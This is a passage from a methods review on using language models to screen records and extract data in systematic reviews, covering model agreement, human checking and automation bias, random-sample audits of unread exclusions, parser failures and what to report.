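Some researchers apply the same rule to repeated runs of a single model. Hida, Ribeiro and Yahata (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran 12 models five times each on 518 records from two software engineering reviews. Even at a temperature of zero, many of the models changed some of their ratings between runs. Agreement ranged from 0.55 to 1, where 1 is perfect. Hida and colleagues recommend accepting a decision only if all the runs agree, sending the rest to people, and checking a sample of the unanimous decisions. They did not test how many relevant records this rule would lose.

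Their own results show how this method could fail. In the first review, Claude 3 Haiku and a small Llama model were each right 61.1% of the time in every run, which is the accuracy a model would get by excluding all 126 records. If both models did that, they would have agreed on every record, so none would have gone to a person and all 49 relevant studies would have been lost.

Hida and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Thode and colleagues, in which combining different models by unanimity gave 99% recall and 27% precision. "Unanimity" could mean that all models had to agree to include a record or that all had to agree to exclude it. The high recall and low precision suggest that Thode and colleagues required unanimity only for exclusion, so any one model could keep a record.

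### Agreement levels in a 2026 protocol

In *Comparative Efficacy and Acceptability of Transdiagnostic Psychotherapies for Emotional Disorders*, a protocol published in October 2026, Cai, Zeng and colleagues plan to screen records with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two people will first screen a random 10% of the records. The team will use the models only if each agrees with these two people on at least 90% of that sample and the models agree with each other on at least 95%. People will then read every record that either model includes, so the models will decide alone only when both exclude a record.

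This arrangement has people check the right records, but the entry test is too easy. If 3% of the records are relevant, two models that exclude everything would agree with the reviewers on 97% of the records and with each other on all of them, so the pair would pass on both measures and miss every relevant study. Cai and colleagues will also measure sensitivity, and requiring a minimum sensitivity would rule out such a pair.

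The 95% requirement can also work against the purpose of using two models. Two copies of the same model would meet it easily, but the second would add almost nothing. The team needs two models that each include relevant records the other misses, and such a pair will disagree more often.

Disagreements create more reading in some reviews than in others. In *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback*, the review mentioned earlier that screened with two models, 303 records with abstracts went to a person, who kept 80 and dropped 223 as irrelevant.

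### Two models extracting the same data

Agreement between models should be stronger evidence in data extraction than in screening, because extraction has many possible wrong answers. Two models that misread a paper for unrelated reasons will rarely extract the same wrong number.

Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative large language models for automated data extraction in living systematic reviews*, had GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus extract 23 items from reports of clinical trials. On 17 test papers, the models gave the same answer to 342 of 391 items (87%), and 94% of those answers were correct. On the other 49 items, GPT-4 Turbo was right 41% of the time and Claude 50%. These figures imply that GPT-4 Turbo made about 50 errors, about 29 of them on items where the models disagreed. If a person had checked only the 49 disagreements (13% of items), they would have found more than half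 of GPT-4 Turbo's errors but missed about 21 wrong answers on which both models agreed.

Khan and colleagues then showed each model the other's answer and asked it to reconsider. The models' answers were no longer independent, as with the actor-critic pairs described earlier. The models then agreed on 25 of the 49 items, and 76% of these shared answers were correct. This roughly halved the number of items left for a person to check, but about six of the 25 were wrong and no longer flagged. A team that wants to find errors should send the original disagreements to a person, and could include the models' revised answers.

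Newer models also share extraction errors. Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to fill in 384 fields from eight studies of repeat knee surgery in young people. GPT-5.2 was wrong on 25 fields and Gemini on 21, and both were wrong on 15 of the same fields. Independent errors would have overlapped on one or two. Comparing the models' answers still flags a field if they give different wrong answers, but if they give the same wrong answer, nobody checks it.

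Both models also gave incomplete answers to 28 fields, for example by reporting an average without its range. If people check only the fields where the models disagree, they will miss details that both models leave out. Vivekanantha and colleagues report that at least one model was fully correct on 365 fields (95%), but the counts in their results table add up to 339 (88%).

How far a team can trust agreement between models depends on the kind of item. Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues (2026), in *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other*, compared GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Sonar Pro on 22 items from each of 91 papers about AI for brain scans. All four models agreed on 910 of 1,994 items (46%). Before seeing how well agreement worked, the researchers had sorted the items by how much interpretation they required.

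| Complexity of the item | Unanimous answers | Share that exactly matched the experts' answer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 524 | 97% |
| Medium | 365 | 73% |
| High | 21 | 38% |

Some of the mismatches were only differences in wording. After people allowed for these, the error rate among all unanimous answers fell from 14.2% to 4.7%. Sanlier and colleagues don't give the corrected rate for each level of complexity, so the table probably exaggerates the differences between levels. The models also agreed with one another more than with the experts. Shared errors would produce such a gap, but differences in how the experts wrote their labels explain part of it.

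Sanlier and colleagues simulated several ways of using agreement to divide the work. In one, the team accepts unanimous answers, quickly checks items on which three of the four models agree, and reviews the rest in full. This would cut the work by an estimated 59% if a quick check takes a fifth of the effort of a full review. In a more cautious version, the team accepts only unanimous answers to low-complexity items, which would automate 26% of the extraction with an exact-match error rate of 3.4%. Sanlier and colleagues recommend accepting the models' answers for some low-complexity items, having people quickly verify medium-complexity ones, and leaving high-complexity ones to experts, instead of using one agreement level for every item.

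The models' answers can still save time on items that people review in full. When all four models gave different answers, at least one had the same meaning as the experts' answer 96% of the time. A reviewer could therefore start from the four answers and look for a passage in the paper that supports one of them, though occasionally all four are wrong.

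## Human checking and audits of the records nobody checked

In the workflow that Hilkenmeier and colleagues propose, one person can settle a record on which the models disagree. Most simulations of human checking assume that this person is right, but people also miss relevant studies, and they may miss more if they can see that a model has already excluded the record. Checking also can't find relevant studies among the records that nobody reads, so a team needs an audit to estimate how many it has lost there.

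### How often people are wrong

Pairs of screeners missed about 3% of relevant studies in the randomised trial where single screeners missed 13%, according to Affengruber, Dobrescu and colleagues (2022) in *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening*. That is slightly more than the 2% expected if the two screeners' errors were independent. The share that single screeners miss varies widely between reviews. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews* cites a median of 5% and a range from 0 to 58%.

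This variation comes partly from the screeners and partly from the reference standard. The three researchers who screened a test set for Sanghera and colleagues found only 72% to 77.5% of the studies included in the finished reviews, but that is a harsh standard for people who see only abstracts. Volunteers on the Cochrane Crowd platform found 109 of 123 eligible studies (89%) for *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety* after training on five practice records. *Text mining to support abstract screening for knowledge syntheses* cites recall from 47% to 90% for individual reviewers.

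*Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* (Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues, 2020) reports a commonly quoted error rate of 10.76%, the share of single reviewers' decisions across 25 reviews that disagreed with the final list of included studies. Most of these errors were unnecessary inclusions, so the rate is not the share of relevant studies that reviewers missed. Only about 5.5% of the records were in the final reviews, which means wrong exclusions can account for at most roughly a quarter of the errors. The rate also leaves out any study that both reviewers wrongly excluded, because it never reached the final list.

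If a cutoff flags all six wrong exclusions in the first example, a checker who recognises 87% of relevant records would recover about five of them, and one who recognises 47% would recover about three. Flagged records are probably harder to judge than average, so it makes sense to have two people read each one when there are only a few hundred.

People who check extracted data catch some kinds of error much more often than others. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed 2,784 online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions, each with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had written the values themselves and planted errors in some. The workers caught 82% of the errors with wrong digits, about 77% of those where the value came from the wrong cell, and only 31% of those that required them to apply a rule about which emissions count.

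In a review, the equivalent errors would be a mistyped standard deviation, a result from the wrong week, and the number of people analysed given in place of the number randomised. Trained reviewers would probably do better than online workers who spent about a minute on each table. But anyone who only compares the digits with the paper will approve a number that the model copied correctly but mislabelled.

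Workers who had to type a correction for each value they rejected also let more errors through, although their overall accuracy hardly changed. An extraction form could let the checker mark an item as wrong with one click and leave the correction for later.

### Whether the model's answer sways the checker

Everyone in that experiment saw an AI answer, so it can't show what people would have decided without one. *Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) randomly assigned 977 people to screen abstracts with an AI recommendation, an AI disapproval or no AI input. The AI's verdict consistently biased the decisions of both students and professionals, while the journal's prestige had much less influence.

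Expertise seems to protect people only partly from following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Something similar happens in screening, where a checker may see a hundred correct exclusions before the first wrong one.

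People don't always defer to software. In *Assessing the accuracy of machine-assisted abstract screening with DistillerAI*, an older screening program conflicted with human screeners on 8% of abstracts, and the second reviewers who settled these conflicts mostly sided with the person. They were probably right, since the program kept only 2% of the abstracts, while the original review had kept 10%.

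None of these experiments varied a confidence score shown beside the answer. A label such as "95% confident" presumably makes people defer to the answer more, and a low score may make them check it more carefully, but these are guesses.

### Hiding the answer or revealing it later

The main reason to hide the model's decision is to keep the checker's judgment independent. If a checker would miss 13% of relevant records without seeing the model's decision but 40% (an invented figure) after seeing "exclude", the expected number of the six studies recovered would fall from 5.2 to 3.6.

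Turning off the display may not be enough. If the queue contains only records that the model excluded, the checker still knows the model's answer and soon learns that almost all of them are irrelevant. The team can mix in records that the model kept, along with some studies it already knows to be relevant. The share of those known studies that the checker keeps gives a rough measure of the checker's recall. The team can also shuffle the queue, because the order of the records can reveal the score. *A systematic literature review (SLR) on the adoption of artificial intelligence-assisted SLRS* reports concern that ranking influences inclusion decisions.

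Screening software can make it difficult to hide a model's decisions from reviewers. *TiAb Review Plugin* has a switch that hides colleagues' decisions but still shows the model's, and *AISysRev* (2025) has a view that shows several models' recommendations to the person screening a paper. If two reviewers see the same wrong answer from a model, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Showing the checker the model's answer saves time, especially in extraction, where the checker can use a quotation and page number to find the passage. It can also expose human mistakes, because the model is sometimes right when the person is wrong. In screening, a team can get most of both benefits by having the person decide first and then revealing the model's decision and reason, so that only disagreements need a second look.

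Extracting everything again without seeing the model's values would use up most of the time saved, so a team might do this only for the numbers that enter the meta-analysis. The team can also measure what checking achieves. *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* compared AI-assisted and traditional extraction, run in parallel in six ongoing reviews, with blinded adjudicators.

### When the reference standard is wrong

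Human mistakes also distort measured calibration, because the reference standard consists of human decisions. In *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening*, Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of every disagreement between people and models in six software-engineering reviews. They traced five of the 108 disagreements in their results table to human error, and in four of these, people had wrongly kept a paper that the models excluded. The true number of human errors is probably higher, because a paper that both people and models wrongly excluded causes no disagreement.

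Other apparent model errors concern records that are hard for anyone to judge. In *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance*, an AI system made 29 errors on 160 abstracts, including six on abstracts where the human reviewers had disagreed. The system was wrong on 27% of the disputed abstracts and 17% of the rest, but there were too few abstracts to be sure this difference is real.

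Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated but the reference standard is wrong on a random 5% of records. For decisions with a confidence of *c*, the measured accuracy is

0.95 × *c* + 0.05 × (1 − *c*)

Decisions made with 0.99 confidence then appear to be right 94% of the time, and those made with 0.60 confidence appear to be right 59% of the time. The model looks overconfident, mostly at the top of the scale, and a team that recalibrates on these labels will lower scores that were correct.

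Even a few wrong human labels can distort an audit of exclusions. If 50 of the 5,000 records a model excluded are truly relevant, and human reviewers wrongly marked 1% of the other 4,950 as relevant, the model will appear to have missed about 100 studies rather than 50.

Mistakes that people share with the model make it look more accurate than it is. If both wrongly exclude studies with vague abstracts, the reference standard counts those exclusions as correct. People who have seen the model's answers are especially likely to share its mistakes, so a team should label its test and audit samples without seeing any model output. Correcting the labels afterwards by rereading only the disagreements can also favour the model, because it can remove errors that counted against the model but none that counted in its favour. Rereading a random sample of the agreements shows how large that bias is.

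### Auditing the exclusions with a random sample

*ARISMA* (2026), a set of guidelines for reviews that use AI, does not let the model exclude records on its own when trust in it is low or moderate. At low trust, the model only ranks or labels records for people to screen. At moderate trust, it may recommend exclusions, but people make the decision. A team that excludes records without anyone reading them has to estimate how many relevant ones it missed.

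Suppose the model excluded 5,000 records that nobody read, and people found 60 relevant studies among the rest. The team draws 300 of the exclusions at random and finds no relevant record. Even if the 5,000 contained 48 relevant records, there would be about a 5% chance of this result:

(1 − 300/5,000)⁴⁸ = 0.94⁴⁸ ≈ 0.05

With 49 or more missed studies, the chance falls below 5%. The team can therefore be 95% confident that it missed at most 48 studies, so its recall could be as low as 60 out of 108, or 56%. The table gives the corresponding limits for other results.

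| Exclusions read | Relevant records among them | Most relevant records the 5,000 could contain | Recall could be as low as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 48 | 56% |
| 300 | 1 | 76 | 44% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 13 | 82% |
| 2,640 | 0 | 3 | 95% |

To rule out four or more missed studies, people have to read about 2,640 exclusions, more than half of the total, and find no eligible studies among them. Few teams can do that for a single review, but a sample of 300 is still worth reading because it can reveal a large failure. If the model had wrongly excluded 150 eligible studies, the sample would almost certainly contain at least one of them.

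These limits assume that the auditors recognise every relevant record. If they recognise only 87%, the limit in the first row rises from 48 to 55 and recall could be as low as 52%. Two people should therefore read the sample.

If the sample of 300 contains one relevant record, that record represents about 17 among the 5,000, so adding it to the review isn't enough. The team should find out why the model excluded it, lower the cutoff or change the prompt, and then draw a new sample.

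### Other ways to look for missed studies

Reading the exclusions nearest the cutoff usually finds more relevant studies per hour than reading a random sample. But the team can't scale up the result to all the exclusions, because records near the cutoff are not typical. If it reads the nearest 500 of 5,000 exclusions and finds nine relevant studies, the 5,000 probably contain far fewer than 90. The team also can't tell from those nine how many relevant studies the model confidently excluded further from the cutoff.

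The two methods work well together. After reading the nearest 500 records, the team can draw 300 at random from the other 4,500. If none of the 300 is relevant, up to 43 missed studies could remain, so recall is at least 69 out of 112, or 62%.

Citation chasing means looking for missed studies in the reference lists of included studies, or among later papers that cite them. It doesn't depend on the model's score, so it can find studies that the model confidently excluded. Affengruber and colleagues found only one study that measured how well this recovers studies wrongly excluded during screening. In an orthopaedic review, two screeners had wrongly excluded 11 of 134 eligible publications because their titles and abstracts were uninformative. Checking reference lists recovered all 11, but searching for later citing papers recovered none.

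The perfect result for reference lists is partly circular, because nobody would have known about a wrongly excluded paper that no list mentioned. Checking reference lists is most likely to miss recent and rarely cited studies, and it gives no estimate of how many remain. When it turns up an eligible study, the team should check whether the original search had returned it. If it had, the error was in the screening; otherwise the search missed the study, and no cutoff would have helped.

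The easiest test is to run studies that the team already knows are relevant through the whole process. If the process excludes one, the team can see what went wrong. If it keeps all 20 of 20, the team can be 95% confident that recall is at least 86% for studies like those, but well-known studies may be easier to recognise than the rest. The test is therefore most useful for catching failures, and the team can rerun it in minutes after any change.

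### Checks that don't depend on confidence

Some problems require a human check or a new test however confident the model is.

| Event | What the team should do |
|---|---|
| The software cannot read the model's answer | Try again, then send the record to a person |
| The model refuses, or the service returns an error | Try again, then send the record to a person |
| The record has no abstract | Have a person read the record and, if necessary, the paper |
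| The model version, its settings or the prompt changes | Rerun the labelled sample and the known studies, and test the cutoff again |
| The eligibility criteria change | Relabel the sample under the new criteria, run the same tests, and screen the earlier exclusions again |
| The team updates the search or adds a database | Test a random sample of the new records and audit the new exclusions separately |

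The first two rows depend on the parser, the code that turns the model's text into a decision. A parser that looks for the word "include" and records everything else as "exclude" will turn a refusal, an answer cut off halfway or a reply of "eligible" into an exclusion. If the software also fills in a missing relevance score with zero, the record goes to the bottom of the list, where people are least likely to check it.

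Such failures are not random either. In Hilkenmeier and colleagues' study, Gemini refused to judge records on subjects such as child trafficking, and a parser that defaults to "exclude" would have removed them. With such a parser, a short outage could remove hundreds of consecutive records, perhaps all from one database.

Sanghera and colleagues repeated failed requests and recorded "include" if there was still no readable decision. This protects recall but adds some reading. Recording "no decision" as a separate outcome and sending those records to a person is even better, because the team can then count the failures. Before screening starts, the team should test the parser with an empty reply, a refusal and a truncated answer, and confirm that all three reach a person.

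Records without abstracts are common enough to need their own rule. Sanghera and colleagues dropped 8,604 of them, 6.7% of their search results, so their recall figures don't cover them. In *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback*, 602 of the 1,484 records that remained after abstract screening had no abstract, and the team sent such records to people. Hida and colleagues found that removing abstracts consistently made models screen worse. One experiment cited in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* found that models did better with titles alone, but a title often leaves out the study design or the patients.

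A model that screens well under one set of criteria can perform poorly under another. Mäntylä and colleagues used the same two models in all six reviews. One review sought studies conducted in the software industry, and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any claim of industrial relevance. Keeping every paper that either model included would have left 228 of 445 papers, while the human reviewer kept 33. This error was easy to notice because it left so many extra papers to read. Applying a criterion too narrowly is harder to notice, because it excludes relevant papers that nobody then reads. In the same review, a model classified Volvo Trucks as outside the software industry, although the researcher counted any company that develops software.

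Small changes to a prompt also matter. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled* cites a study in which changing the rating scale from 1–5 to 1–10 significantly changed the results. A newer model isn't necessarily safer either. In *TiAb Review Plugin*, none of nine additional models exceeded the reference model's recall, and the newest tended to gain precision and lose recall. Answers can vary between identical runs, so the team should run the old set-up twice before comparing it with the new one, to see how many decisions change when the set-up stays the same.

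An updated search needs its own audit, but a small update is much easier to audit than the original search. If the update adds 400 exclusions and a random 300 of them contain nothing relevant, the team can be 95% confident that it missed at most two relevant studies among the 400.

### What to record and publish

Flemyng reproduces Cochrane's standard disclosure text for reviews that use AI. Review authors fill in the tool's name, version, developer, date of use, purpose and parameters, then describe the human oversight, the validation and the limitations. The cutoff could go under parameters, but nothing in the text prompts authors to report the share of records flagged or the counts readers need to judge the routing. For the review with 5,000 unread exclusions, a fuller report could look like this (the details are invented).

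| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and dates | Exact version and settings, used from 2 to 4 November 2026 |
| Prompt and criteria | Full text, with the date of every change |
| Cutoff and how the team set it | People read every record with a relevance probability of 0.05 or more; the team fixed this on a random labelled sample before screening the rest |
| Share sent to a person | 1,000 of 6,000 records (17%), including 15 with no readable decision |
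| Counts for the records people read | Model included: 50 relevant, 250 not; model excluded: 8 relevant, 677 not; no decision: 2 relevant, 13 not |
| Audit of the unread exclusions | 300 of 5,000 drawn at random and read by two people without the model's output; none relevant, so up to 48 missed |

The audit counts have to stay separate from the counts for flagged records. People read every flagged record but only 6% of the remaining exclusions, so adding the two counts together would make the losses look much smaller than they may be.

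The report should also state how many model decisions the checkers reversed and how many of the known relevant studies hidden in their queue they kept. If they reversed almost nothing, either the model was right or the checkers were following it, and the hidden studies help distinguish the two. *TiAb Review Plugin* saves every decision as a separate row with the reviewer or model run, the time and the software version. If such a file also included the scores, publishing it would let other researchers test a different cutoff on the records that people read.
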